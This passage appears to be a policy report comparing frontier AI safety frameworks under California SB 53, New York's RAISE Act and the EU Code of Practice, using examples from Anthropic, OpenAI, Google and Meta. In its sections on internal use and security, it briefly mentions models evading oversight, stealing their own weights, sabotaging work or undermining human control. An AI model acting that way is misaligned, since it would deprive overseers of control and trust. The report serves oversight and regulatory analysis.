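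Even the specific answer leaves some room for argument, because the measured difference is uncertain. If scores within each group of 50 have a standard deviation of 8 steps, the standard error of the difference is √(8²/50 + 8²/50), or 1.6 steps. The 95% confidence interval is then about 12 ± 3.1, or roughly 9 to 15, so the model's real advantage might be below 10. This developer's rule uses the measured average, so the model is over the threshold. A measured difference of 8 would fall below it, even though the real advantage could be as high as 11. A more cautious developer would act when the top of the interval reached 10. The company would also need similar tests for the other routes to catastrophic harm.

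Both answers might satisfy SB 53. The item requires the developer to describe how it approaches defining and assessing thresholds, and the first developer has done so by saying that it relies on science and expert judgement and tests at several points. The item does not expressly require it to publish the thresholds or to use numbers. The second developer has gone well beyond what the act requires, and it must now run the trial it described.

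California's Attorney General would still have a reasonable case against the vague answer. The act defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and a statement that the company will use suitable methods at appropriate points is hardly a protocol. The Legislature also found that reporting had to be standardized and objective, which could lead a court to read "describes" as requiring more detail. The company could respond that the Legislature listed specific items for transparency reports, such as the release date and the languages a model supports, and could have listed the thresholds in the same way.

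In New York, the first answer would be much harder to defend because it contains almost no detail about how the company handles anything. The second would very probably pass. The difficult cases will fall in between, such as a framework that describes its trial carefully but omits the score at which the model crosses the threshold. That framework would clearly have failed under the bill New York first considered, because no third party could check whether the company had applied its own threshold. Under the act that takes effect in January 2027, the company can argue that it has described its method in detail and that the score is a matter for its own judgement.

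## Writing the framework under the EU Code, and how the regimes compare

A developer that has signed the EU Code would find it much harder to leave out the score at which a model crosses its threshold. Its framework must define measurable levels of risk and justify the rule for deciding whether a model at a given level is safe enough to release. None of the state laws requires either. In other places, the Code requires only a "high-level description" of the developer's work.

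### How Article 55 leads to a framework

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk to evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave); to assess and mitigate systemic risks; to track and report serious incidents; and to keep the model and its physical infrastructure secure. The article does not mention a safety framework, and the Act gives little guidance on how much testing is enough or what to do about a bad result.

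*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) sets out ten commitments on safety and security. The first is to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework for keeping the systemic risks from the signatory's models acceptable. The other nine cover most of the work that the framework describes, such as analysing risks and securing model weights.

A provider may rely on the Code until there is a harmonised standard (a European technical standard requested by the Commission). A provider that meets such a standard is legally presumed to comply with the duties the standard covers. Following the Code offers weaker protection because it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The European Commission's *General FAQ* notes that only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively.

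A provider that has not signed the Code will probably need something like a framework anyway, because without a written procedure it would struggle to prove to the Commission that it assesses and mitigates risks. A large American developer could start from the framework it publishes under California law.

### The harms that count as systemic

Under the Act, a systemic risk must be specific to a model's high-impact capabilities, which are abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market because of the model's reach or actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", for example from one model to hundreds of products that other companies build on it.

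This definition has no minimum number of deaths or dollars, and the harm need not come from a single incident. If a thousand swindlers each used a model to steal $2 million, the harm would fall outside the state laws but might count as a systemic risk in Europe. That would depend partly on the model's abilities. If older models could run the same frauds equally well, the risk would not be specific to high-impact capabilities.

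Signatories do not have to work out every risk from the definition. An appendix to the Code lists four that all of them must assess:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, meaning help with large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure;
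- harmful manipulation, in which a model's persuasion or deception distorts the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

The Code's cyber offence category covers criminals who use a model to attack hospitals but check every step themselves. The state definition largely leaves them out. The Code's weapons category is also wider, because it includes significantly lowering the barriers for an attacker, whereas the state laws refer to "expert-level" assistance. The Code also covers manipulation, which is not in the state definition.

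The signatory must then look for other systemic risks. It lists candidates, such as major accidents, loss of privacy or concentration of power. It examines the nature and sources of each and keeps those that meet the Act's definition. Two signatories with similar models could easily end up with different lists.

### What goes into the framework

Measure 1.1 of the Code requires the framework to describe, at a high level, all the signatory's existing and planned processes for assessing and mitigating systemic risk. This description covers many topics that the state laws list separately, including cybersecurity and incident reporting. Measure 1.1 also requires several specific items.

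The signatory must describe and justify its trigger points, the moments at which it will run lighter tests on a model. It can define them by time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. These tests may be automated and need not meet the Code's standards for a full evaluation. The signatory must carry out a full evaluation at least before it places the model on the market, and a bad result in a lighter test may mean starting the full assessment early.

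Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and runs a light test at 10²⁵ operations and again each time the total has grown fourfold. The second test would come at 4 × 10²⁵, but training would end before the third, at 1.6 × 10²⁶, so two-thirds of the training would happen after the last light test. Testing at each doubling would add tests at 2 × 10²⁵ and 8 × 10²⁵, and only the final third of the training would come after the last one. A developer that has to justify its trigger points is more likely to notice this kind of gap, and the AI Office can ask about it.

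The framework must also set out the signatory's systemic risk tiers, the Code's version of capability thresholds. The signatory must define each tier in measurable terms based on what the model can do, and may also use the model's tendencies or an estimate of the risk. At least one tier for each risk must be above the model's current level, so a signatory whose model reaches the top tier has to write a new one, much as Anthropic promised in 2023 to do with its ASL levels.

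A signatory must use tiers for the four listed risks, but may use another kind of acceptance criterion for other risks if tiers are unsuitable. Setting tiers for manipulation, one of the listed risks, will be awkward. A company can measure in an experiment how far a conversation with its model shifts people's opinions, but it is much harder to say what size of shift would endanger an election.

The framework must also describe, at a high level, the safety and security measures that the signatory would need at each tier. This makes it harder for a signatory to put off planning its response until it sees an alarming result. But because the description only has to be high-level, a signatory might write that it will filter dangerous requests and restrict access without saying how well the filters must work.

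Forecasts are the most unusual requirement. For each risk with tiers, the signatory must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its models have reached. It may give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions and uncertainties.

The imaginary developer's weapons trial has a threshold of 10 extra steps. If three models released six months apart gave advantages of 2, 3 and 4 steps, a straight line would reach the threshold three years after the third model. But the latest measurement could be wrong by about 3 steps in either direction, which alone widens the range to between 18 months and four and a half years. If progress is speeding up, the threshold may be less than 18 months away. A forecast this uncertain is still useful for deciding when to start building safeguards that take a year to finish.

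The signatory must also state whether governments or other outsiders influence its decision to proceed with a model, other than through the results of independent evaluations, and if so, by what process. A company that consults nobody can say so, but one that lets a government agency object before release would have to explain how.

The Code's item on responsibility is much more specific than the states' item on internal governance. Measure 1.1 requires the framework to describe how the signatory allocates responsibility for systemic risk, and Commitment 8 divides that responsibility into four parts: overseeing the process, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking that it is adequate. A signatory is presumed to have allocated responsibility properly if it follows a model structure. In that structure, a board committee oversees the process, and the executives who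 run research and products manage the risks. Another executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors their work and must not also run the research or product business. An internal audit chief or someone in a similar role checks that the work is adequate.

A company whose head of research also monitors compliance with the framework would lose the presumption, though it could still argue that its arrangement works. Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act* warns that the Code's guidelines on compliance and audit structures may conflict with companies' existing arrangements. Such conflicts seem most likely at young companies where a few senior researchers make most of the important decisions. The Code has simpler options for small and medium-sized firms, but many frontier developers will be too large to use them.

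Finally, the framework must describe how the signatory updates it and who must approve updates. This process includes a periodic assessment of whether the framework is adequate and whether the signatory has followed it. The signatory must record any departures from the framework and the reasons for them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act do not expressly require a company to list its own breaches in its yearly review.

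### Turning a tier into a decision

Under Commitment 4, the signatory writes criteria that determine what it may do with a model that reaches a tier. These criteria usually take safeguards into account, so reaching a tier does not automatically make a model's risk unacceptable. The signatory applies them to each systemic risk and to the overall risk, because several risks that look tolerable alone may be unacceptable together.

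The signatory must add a safety margin that allows for three sources of error. The model may become more capable after the test. The test may have missed abilities that a more skilled user could draw out. And the safeguards may fail, or someone may find a way around them.

In the weapons trial, for example, suppose a later model gives people an advantage of 8 steps, against a threshold of 10. The developer's original rule would treat the model as below the threshold. Under the Code, the developer might subtract 3 steps from the threshold for sampling error and 2 for tools it expects to add after release. It would then act at a measured advantage of 5, which this model exceeds by 3 steps.

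Suppose that under the framework, the risk at this tier is acceptable only if at most 5% of expert attempts to get weapons help succeed. Testers make 1,000 attempts and 30 succeed, or 3%. The developer assumes that real attackers would succeed twice as often because it expects them to have more time. That gives 6%, so the model fails.

Samwald and colleagues wrote that signatories will "only proceed" with developing, marketing or using a model if its systemic risks are acceptable. The developer in the example could improve its filters or limit access to customers it has vetted, but it would have to assess the risks again before going ahead. If the model were already on sale, the developer might have to withdraw it. A signatory must also act if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable.

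SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no such rule, although a company can bind itself by writing one into its framework. The release ban in New York's original text would have been stricter than the Code in one respect, because it did not depend on the company's own criteria. The Code largely lets the signatory decide what "acceptable" means. The developer in the example could have chosen a threshold of 20 steps or tolerated a 50% success rate, and the same model would have passed.

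### Justifying the criteria

The EU Code guards against lax criteria mainly by requiring signatories to justify them. A signatory must explain why its tiers and other criteria, as it uses them, keep each risk and the overall risk acceptable. Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a developer can describe its approach to thresholds without defending any of them.

The first imaginary developer in the previous section promised suitable methods and expert judgement. That answer would fail under the EU Code because it defines no tier that could be measured or justified. The second developer's trial with 100 biology graduates produces a measurable threshold, but the answer is still incomplete because the developer has not justified setting the threshold at 10 extra steps.

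It might argue that a panel of experts expects any plan with fewer than 24 correct steps to fail. People with only the internet average 14, so an advantage below 10 keeps the average plan under 24. But an average below 24 can still leave many potentially workable plans. If scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8, a model that raises the average to 22 would let about 40% of its users reach 24 steps, almost four times the 11% in the internet group. A better rule would limit the share of people who reach 24.

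Nobody could raise this objection if the framework stated only the threshold of 10. The justification gives the AI Office an argument to test and, perhaps more importantly, makes the developer produce that argument before it has a finished model to sell.

The requirement that risk tiers be "measurable" is less strict than it sounds, because the Code does not define the word and allows signatories to express their risk estimates in qualitative terms such as "moderate" or "critical". The summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu, however, refers to "quantifiable risk tiers". A tier could perhaps depend on whether a panel of experts, using a written scoring guide, agrees that a model can do a particular task. A tier based on whether a model "substantially" helps an attacker would be much harder to defend without some test of what "substantially" means.

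The Code also requires the framework to be "state of the art", which its glossary defines as going beyond best practice. Best practice means the methods that providers of these models accept as the most effective. Under a literal reading, a signatory cannot comply by copying its competitors, and today's leading method will no longer be enough once everyone adopts it. The AI Office is unlikely to apply the definition so strictly, but it could reasonably ask why a signatory uses a weaker method than researchers have published.

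A signatory makes the detailed case for a particular model in a separate Model Report, which it sends to the AI Office when it places the model on the market. The signatory must explain in the report why the risks are acceptable, how large the safety margins are, and what would make that explanation no longer valid. The report also includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so the AI Office can look at some of the evidence itself.

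The public will see much less of this, because a signatory has to publish at most a summary of the framework it gives the AI Office. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the same difference for reports on individual models, which companies publish on their websites in California and send directly to regulators in Europe. The AI Office may therefore have a precise framework that the public cannot read, while the framework published in California may contain few precise commitments.

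### One document for all three regimes

A developer could write a single framework that satisfies SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Code. In the table below, "approach" means the developer must describe its approach to the item, and "in detail" means it must describe in detail how it handles the item. "General description" means the item falls under the Code's high-level description of the signatory's processes and has no separate entry in Measure 1.1.

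| Content item | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code | What a combined document would need |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harms | Catastrophic risk | Catastrophic risk | Four listed systemic risks and any others the signatory identifies | The EU risks, plus serious crimes that a model commits unsupervised |
| Standards and best practices | Approach | In detail | No separate item | The standards the company uses and how its procedures apply them |
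| Thresholds or tiers | Approach | In detail | Measurable tiers, at least one of them not yet reached | Measurable tiers for each harm |
| Criteria for accepting a risk | No separate item | No separate item | Criteria with a justification; the assessment adds a safety margin | The criteria, the reasons for them and the size of the margin |
| Safeguards | Approach | In detail | High-level description for each tier | Detailed safeguards for each tier |
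| Light tests during development | No separate item | No separate item | Trigger points with a justification | A testing schedule and the reasons for it |
| Decision to release or use a model | Approach to reviewing tests and safeguards | In detail | How the criteria determine whether to proceed | Who decides, on what evidence, and which results stop the model |
| Forecasts | None | None | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | A range of dates for each risk, with assumptions |
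| Outside influence on decisions | None | None | Whether governments or others have any, and how | The process, or a statement that there is none |
| Outside assessment | Approach | In detail | General description | Who tests the models, when, and with what access |
| Updating the framework | Approach, with any triggers | In detail, with any triggers | Process and approval | Triggers, process and approval |
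| New report after a model changes | How the developer decides | In detail | No separate item; the Code lists the grounds | A test for substantial changes that includes the Code's grounds |
| Security | Approach for unreleased weights | In detail | General description, with safeguards for each tier | The attackers the company expects and its protection against each |
| Incidents | Approach | In detail | General description | A procedure that covers both definitions and meets the shortest deadlines |
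| Responsibility | Approach to internal governance | In detail | Allocation of responsibilities | Specific roles, with monitoring separate from research and products |
| Internal use | Approach | In detail | General description | A separate section that covers models evading oversight |

SB 53 and the RAISE Act list the same ten items. Four items appear only in the Code: justified acceptance criteria, trigger points, forecasts and the influence of outsiders on decisions. Only the two state acts have separate items for how the company incorporates standards, decides that a changed model needs a new report, and manages the risks of internal use.

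The Code covers a signatory's internal use of its models and treats a model that steals its own weights as an insider threat. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer could therefore argue that a model it keeps for its own researchers is outside the Act altogether. That argument would not work in California or New York, where the framework has to cover such models.

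Several other items look alike in the table but place quite different demands on the company. For example, a company may be able to satisfy the state laws by saying it uses no outside assessors. A signatory to the Code must have qualified independent evaluators test its model unless the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one that has already been through the process. The signatory is also exempt if it searched early and still failed to appoint any evaluators, but it must then allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

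Unlike the state laws, the Code requires a Security Goal that names the attackers the company intends to stop, including insiders and criminals or other non-state groups. It gives security teams a specific threat to plan against by describing such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with several months, a budget of up to €1 million and their own attack infrastructure. The commitment does not apply to a model less capable than one whose weights anyone can download.

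The incident procedure would also have to cover more events. The Code treats the theft of a model's weights as a serious cybersecurity breach even if nobody is hurt, and a signatory must report such a breach within five days of learning of its model's involvement. It must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure to the AI Office within two days.

A combined document creates legal risk in the United States, because a safety margin written for the AI Office could become a commitment that an American attorney general can enforce. The New York State Senate's amended act allows penalties of up to $3 million for each violation after the first. A cautious company might therefore publish only what the states require and put its forecasts, margins and justifications in a separate European document. That would reduce its legal risk, but American readers would lose the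 parts of the framework that best explain the company's decisions.

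## One document or several: what developers have published

A developer that already has a voluntary safety policy can publish it as the framework the law requires, or write a separate document for the law and keep the older policy as it is. Anthropic and OpenAI wrote separate documents. Google and Meta updated their existing frameworks, and Google's does not name any law.

The choice affects what a state can penalise. Suppose a company promised in 2023 to stop training any model it could not secure. If its frontier AI framework includes that promise and the company breaks it, California's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million. If the promise is only in a voluntary policy, breaking it may lose the company staff or customers but does not breach the framework.

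A single document covering several laws is practical. METR (2025) wrote a sample framework for a hypothetical developer, based mainly on the EU Code, and marked which passages come from the Code and which from SB 53. Anyone may copy it, though METR warns that it may not fully adhere to the Code.

### Anthropic and OpenAI: a separate document for the law

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework (FCF) on 19 December 2025, thirteen days before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic was the first major AI company to detail how it would comply, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). The company wrote that it would use the FCF to comply with SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) would remain voluntary. It has since described the FCF as also being part of its response to the RAISE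 Act and the EU Code.

The FCF, which is the legal document, and the voluntary RSP cover different risks. In July 2026, Anthropic listed these risks under the FCF: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage by AI; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Manipulation was not on the list in December, and adding it brings the FCF into line with the four risks that every signatory of the EU Code must assess. The RSP has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research in fields such as AI development, but none for cyberattacks.

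In other respects, Anthropic voluntarily promises more. It publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, explaining whether it should continue developing and deploying its models, and has independent outsiders review them. SB 53 requires no such review. The third major version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls "our voluntary framework", took effect on 24 February 2026. The document tracker ConductAtlas lists a later text dated 14 August 2026.

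OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* (FGF) on 28 May 2026. The 20-page document has no marked redactions. Its first page states that it is both the company's frontier AI framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the company's Safety and Security Framework under the EU Code. The company also mentions other "frontier safety laws" without naming the RAISE Act. OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework (PF) remains a separate document.

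For California, the FGF is therefore the framework itself, while for Europe it summarises a document that OpenAI gives to the AI Office. The public version omits much of what the Code requires. It doesn't forecast when a model will reach the next risk tier, and it promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. The lack of redactions doesn't mean that OpenAI has disclosed everything, because it left these details out of the document entirely.

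### Google, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also 20 pages long with no marked redactions. Version 3.1, published on 17 April 2026, is the fourth in a series that began in May 2024. The closest it comes to naming a law is a footnote linking to Anthropic's page about SB 53.

Even so, Google probably had the laws in mind. The new version recommends stronger security for several dangerous capabilities, to protect against insiders and non-state attackers, the same groups that a Security Goal under the EU Code must name. It also gives more detail on how Google decides whether a risk is acceptable and adds a description of internal governance. But Google does not identify the document as its California framework or its European summary.

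On 8 April 2026, Meta replaced its Frontier AI Framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) calls a "significantly updated and more rigorous version". The new framework focuses on chemical and biological risks, cybersecurity and loss of control. These areas do not include nuclear and radiological weapons, which are in the state definition of catastrophic risk. The framework's governance and transparency sections refer to "evolving regulatory requirements" but do not name any.

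xAI had a Risk Management Framework by December 2025, when METR listed twelve companies with published policies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which assesses AI companies' safety practices, counts xAI among five developers that published or updated fuller frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The other four are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

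| Company | Document | Date | Legal role the company gives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Frontier Compliance Framework | 19 December 2025 | Framework for SB 53 and other rules |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework | 28 May 2026 | Framework for SB 53; public summary for the EU Code |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | None stated |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework, version 2 | 8 April 2026 | None stated in its sections on scope and governance |

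The other seven companies on METR's list were Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Microsoft, Naver and NVIDIA. Some of them may fall below the state thresholds, in which case their policies are voluntary. A policy's title does not indicate its legal status. Microsoft already called its policy the Frontier Governance Framework when OpenAI gave the same name to a document written for regulators.

### Four answers on internal use

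According to the California State Assembly's analysis, amendments to SB 53 removed developers' assessments of the risks of internal use from public disclosure, so the public depends heavily on the framework to learn about those risks. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, reads the act as requiring the framework to explain why the developer considers its safeguards adequate for extensive internal use.

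| Company | Internal use the document covers | What the company undertakes to do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sabotage by AI and loss of control, according to the company's summary of the FCF | Evaluate models against tiers and apply safeguards |
| OpenAI | "In some cases", risks from a model circumventing oversight | Allow internal use, where applicable, if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Google | High-risk uses, such as automating AI research, once a model reaches certain capability levels | Have a governance body find the remaining risk acceptable first |
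| Meta | Internal use of frontier models in general | Assess the risk regularly and send authorities a summary "as appropriate" |

Google DeepMind's answer is the most developed in the three full texts. Google defines a high-risk internal deployment as one that could enable a severe threat, such as employees using a model to build the company's security systems. Once a model is stealthy and aware enough of its situation that Google cannot rule out that it will undermine human control, Google periodically assesses the remaining risk. If that risk is unacceptable, Google adds safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning.

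However, employees could use a new model for high-risk work before Google has established whether it needs internal approval. That approval applies only to models that have reached one of the relevant levels, and Google commits to a full capability assessment before a new model's first external deployment. Suppose employees start using a model to write security software in February, Google assesses it in May, and the public gets it in June. The model could do three months of high-risk work before the assessment showed that it needed approval. Google says it manages risks "as appropriate" throughout development, so it may well test earlier, but the framework does not set a date for doing so.

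OpenAI does not explain which cases "in some cases" covers. Its wording also seems narrower than the law's, because SB 53 gives circumvention of oversight as one example of internal risk, while OpenAI mentions only that example. An employee could use an unreleased model to plan a biological attack without the model evading oversight. OpenAI does screen staff, monitor unusual activity and run models in isolated environments, and it could argue that these security measures address the other internal risks.

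California's reporting schedule applies regardless of what Meta writes in its framework, so the phrase "as appropriate" in Meta's answer cannot loosen it. Meta also promises faster updates if it sees an "unprecedentedly rapid" increase in relevant capabilities. SB 53 does not require faster updates, so this promise would be legally binding only if the document is Meta's framework under the act.

### Which promises are binding

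OpenAI's case is the simplest. In the FGF, the company promises not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless further safeguards reduce it enough. Because OpenAI identifies the FGF as its California framework, the Attorney General can seek a penalty if the company breaks this promise. A promise that appears only in the PF is much harder to enforce.

The two documents aren't fully separate, though. OpenAI writes that they "together describe OpenAI's practices", and the FGF refers readers to an appendix of the PF for more detail on who approves deployments. A prosecutor might argue that this reference makes the appendix part of the framework. OpenAI could reply that it offered the appendix as background and would have copied the text into the FGF if it had meant to be bound by it.

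SB 53 defines a framework by its function, not its title. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework both fit the definition, so a court could in principle treat them as part of the framework even though the companies call them voluntary. The better reading is probably that the duty to comply covers only the framework a company publishes to satisfy the act. Otherwise, every internal protocol on catastrophic risk might become enforceable, and companies would have a strong reason to write fewer of them.

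Despite its silence, Google may have little room to deny that its Frontier Safety Framework is binding. If it has published no other framework, denying this would mean admitting that it had not published one at all. It could avoid that admission by pointing to another document on its website that meets the act's requirements. A one-sentence statement like the one in the FGF would settle the matter for readers.

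SB 53 bans misleading statements, so a company that claimed to be following its voluntary policy while ignoring it could be liable. It could avoid that liability by announcing that it no longer followed the policy, but such an announcement would not excuse a breach of the framework the law requires.

Whether a promise is binding depends first on whether it appears in the document that the company identifies as its framework under the statute. The framework's scope and the promise's wording also matter. OpenAI's FGF covers only models that meet the legal definitions, so a promise about testing does not extend to a smaller model. OpenAI also writes that it "may solicit" advice from outside experts, so it would not break that commitment by consulting nobody.

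### The reasons for separation and the objections

Anthropic says it keeps the RSP voluntary because the policy reflects what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that exceeds or differs from the law. OpenAI (2026) gave a similar reason when it announced the FGF, calling the PF the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. The PF may define catastrophic risk differently from the statutes, and it does not depend on their compute thresholds.

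These arguments are reasonable. If OpenAI had to use the PF as its legal framework, it could be penalised for skipping a promised test on a model too small for SB 53 to cover. The obvious way to avoid that would be to stop promising such tests. A voluntary policy also lets a company try out something like Anthropic's external reviews without risking a penalty if the first attempt goes badly.

Yet keeping the RSP separate from the legal framework weakens one of the main arguments for the law. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it cited the RSP as an example of the practices the act would formalise. In December 2025, Anthropic wrote that the law ensured companies could not quietly abandon these commitments later, and on the same page it announced that the RSP would stay voluntary. It rewrote the RSP two months later. The company published the new version, so the change wasn't quiet, but SB 53 requires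 developers to justify material modifications to the legal framework, not to the RSP. The Future of Life Institute has since urged Anthropic to reverse part of the rewrite.

The law therefore covers only the promises Anthropic makes in the FCF. Anthropic can remove a safeguard that appears only in the RSP without legal consequence under the act, but if the safeguard is also in the FCF, the company must still follow it.

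Critics have a more basic objection to both approaches. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation accepts in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the act holds companies to their own commitments, but complains that it "lacks verification". Merging the two documents would make more promises binding, but outsiders would still struggle to find out whether the company had kept them.

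The Future of Life Institute adds that the five companies' frameworks have "weak teeth" because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority to make decisions. Meta says its Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk decide on deployment. Google refers only to "the appropriate governance function", and *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the update, calls the new governance section thin.

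Illinois will partly address the objection in 2028, when its yearly audits begin. The auditor must report whether a developer has substantially followed its frontier AI framework. If a company has two documents, the act requires the auditor to check the one it wrote for the law but not its voluntary policy.

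## Publishing the framework and keeping it current

California, New York and Illinois require a large frontier developer to publish its legal framework on its website and to review it at least once a year. The developer may weaken or otherwise change any commitment in the framework, but it must publish a material change with a justification within 30 days. Signatories to the EU Code must explain every change to the AI Office, but may not have to tell the public.

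### What the public can read

SB 53 requires the developer to publish its framework "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, with only limited redactions. The law does not define "clearly and conspicuously." A link on the company's safety page would probably be enough, but a file that people could find only by already knowing its address would not. The wording matters in California because developers do not have to send their frameworks to a state agency, so the website may be the only place to find one. In New York, the office that implements the RAISE Act may add its own publication requirements, according to Morrison Foerster.

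SB 53 does not expressly require a developer to keep old versions of its framework online, but readers need them to judge whether the company followed the version in force at a given time. If a company deleted each version when it published a new one, outsiders would have to rely on copies that others happened to save. Anthropic lists the versions of its voluntary RSP back to the first one in 2023.

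In Europe, under Measure 10.2 of the Code, signatories publish a summarised version of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may leave out details that would undermine their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so presumably the signatory decides first and the AI Office can disagree.

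The Code probably means that a company releasing riskier models than before should normally publish a summary, since outside researchers can hardly test its claims without knowing its risk tiers. A signatory might argue that publication is never necessary because the AI Office already has the full text. But the Code separately exempts a signatory from publishing the summary if all its models are about as safe as, or safer than, suitable reference models, such as ones that have already been through a full assessment, and that exemption would be pointless if nobody else had to publish.

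### Deadlines for reviews and changes

In California, a company that completes its yearly framework review and decides to change nothing does not have to tell anyone. The same review and 30-day rules will apply in New York and, according to the National Law Review, in Illinois once those states' framework duties begin.

A signatory to the Code must assess its framework every 12 months, counting from the date it places the model on the market. It must do so sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that it is failing to follow the framework or that the framework is becoming inadequate. Those grounds can include a serious incident or near miss, even one involving another company's similar model.

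| | State laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | The framework, less permitted redactions | A summary, if necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Every 12 months, or sooner if there are grounds |
| Changes the company must explain | Material changes | All changes, in a changelog with a version number and date |
| Deadline after a change | 30 days to publish it with a justification | Five business days to give the AI Office the unredacted text; no fixed date for the public summary |

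Suppose a developer subject to both regimes makes a material change on Tuesday 18 August 2026. The European deadline runs from the day the update has all the internal approvals it needs. If that is also 18 August, the developer must give the AI Office access by 25 August. In California, the developer must publish the new framework and the justification for the change by 17 September. Until it does, the public may be reading a framework the company has already replaced.

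SB 53 does not specify whether the 30 days start when the company approves a change or when the change takes effect. If the company approved a change on 18 August and it took effect on 1 September, counting from the later date would move the deadline to 1 October. A cautious company would count from 18 August.

### Deciding whether a change is material

SB 53 does not define a "material modification" to a framework. Its rule for counting training compute uses a similar phrase for changes to a model, but that does little to clarify which changes to a document are material. In securities law, American courts treat a fact as material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. A court could adapt that test by asking whether a change would matter to someone who relies on the framework to predict how the company will manage catastrophic risk.

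By that test, a short edit can be material. In May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote in the RSP to exclude sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security standard had to stop. The previous version had expressly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state. Anthropic called this a minor revision, but someone worried about an employee stealing a model's weights would think it important, and in a framework required by law it would probably have needed a justification.

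Clarifications are harder to classify. In April 2026, Anthropic reworded one of its thresholds to make clear that it referred to a doubling in the rate of AI progress, not in the productivity of researchers. The company wrote that this did not significantly change the policy's substance. That is fair if Anthropic had always read the threshold that way, but a reader who had understood the old wording differently would now expect the company to act at a different point.

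A change that strengthens a framework can be material too. When Anthropic added harmful manipulation to the FCF, it changed what it undertakes to assess, so it probably had to publish a justification even though few people would object to the addition.

A company could also make a large change through several small ones. The imaginary developer whose weapons threshold is 10 extra correct steps could raise it to 11, then 12, then 13, and call each change immaterial because its trial is only accurate to within about 3 steps. A model with a measured advantage of 12 would have crossed the original threshold but not the final one. A court might treat the three changes as one modification, but SB 53 does not address the question. The EU Code avoids the problem by requiring a changelog entry for every update.

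The company initially decides which changes are material. The FGF makes OpenAI's legal department responsible for overseeing updates. Material updates go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", which may not require approval from either body. OpenAI promises to publish the changes and its reasons within 30 days, but it does not define "material" either.

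### Weakening a commitment

SB 53 sets no standard for the justification, and no official has to approve the change. A developer could explain that its threshold was stricter than its competitors' and publish a looser one. It could also lawfully say that it wanted to release its model sooner, if that were true. It could not safely give a false reason, because the act bans misleading statements.

The 30-day period could also let the developer release a model under a revised framework before publishing it. Suppose its tests on 10 August show that a new model has crossed a threshold, and its framework forbids release until the developer has built better safeguards. The developer raises the threshold on 18 August, releases the model on 19 August, and publishes the new framework on 17 September. It would argue that it complied with the framework in force on the day of release. The Attorney General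 could respond that a company must comply with the framework it has published, and that leaving the old text online misled the public.

I think the Attorney General has the better argument, since a published commitment means little if the company can privately replace it the day before it applies. The act's text does not settle the matter, though. The developer would struggle to keep the change secret for long, because the transparency report due by the release date must explain how the developer followed its framework.

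Weakening a commitment is harder under the EU Code. The signatory would have to justify the new threshold as it did the old one and give the AI Office the new text within days. But this safeguard depends on the AI Office objecting, because the public might never see either version.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic describes version 3.0 of the RSP, which took effect on 24 February 2026, as a comprehensive rewrite. It loosened the company's 2023 commitment to pause training, though Anthropic clarified in April that it remained free to pause development "even if not required by the RSP". The rewrite also introduced the Risk Reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap with detailed safety goals.

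The 30-day rule did not apply because the RSP is not Anthropic's legal framework. The company still published its reasons for the changes on the day the new version took effect. Anthropic wrote that it had learned about the policy's benefits and shortcomings from more than two years of using it. It wanted to reinforce what had worked, improve the rest, and make its decisions more transparent and accountable.

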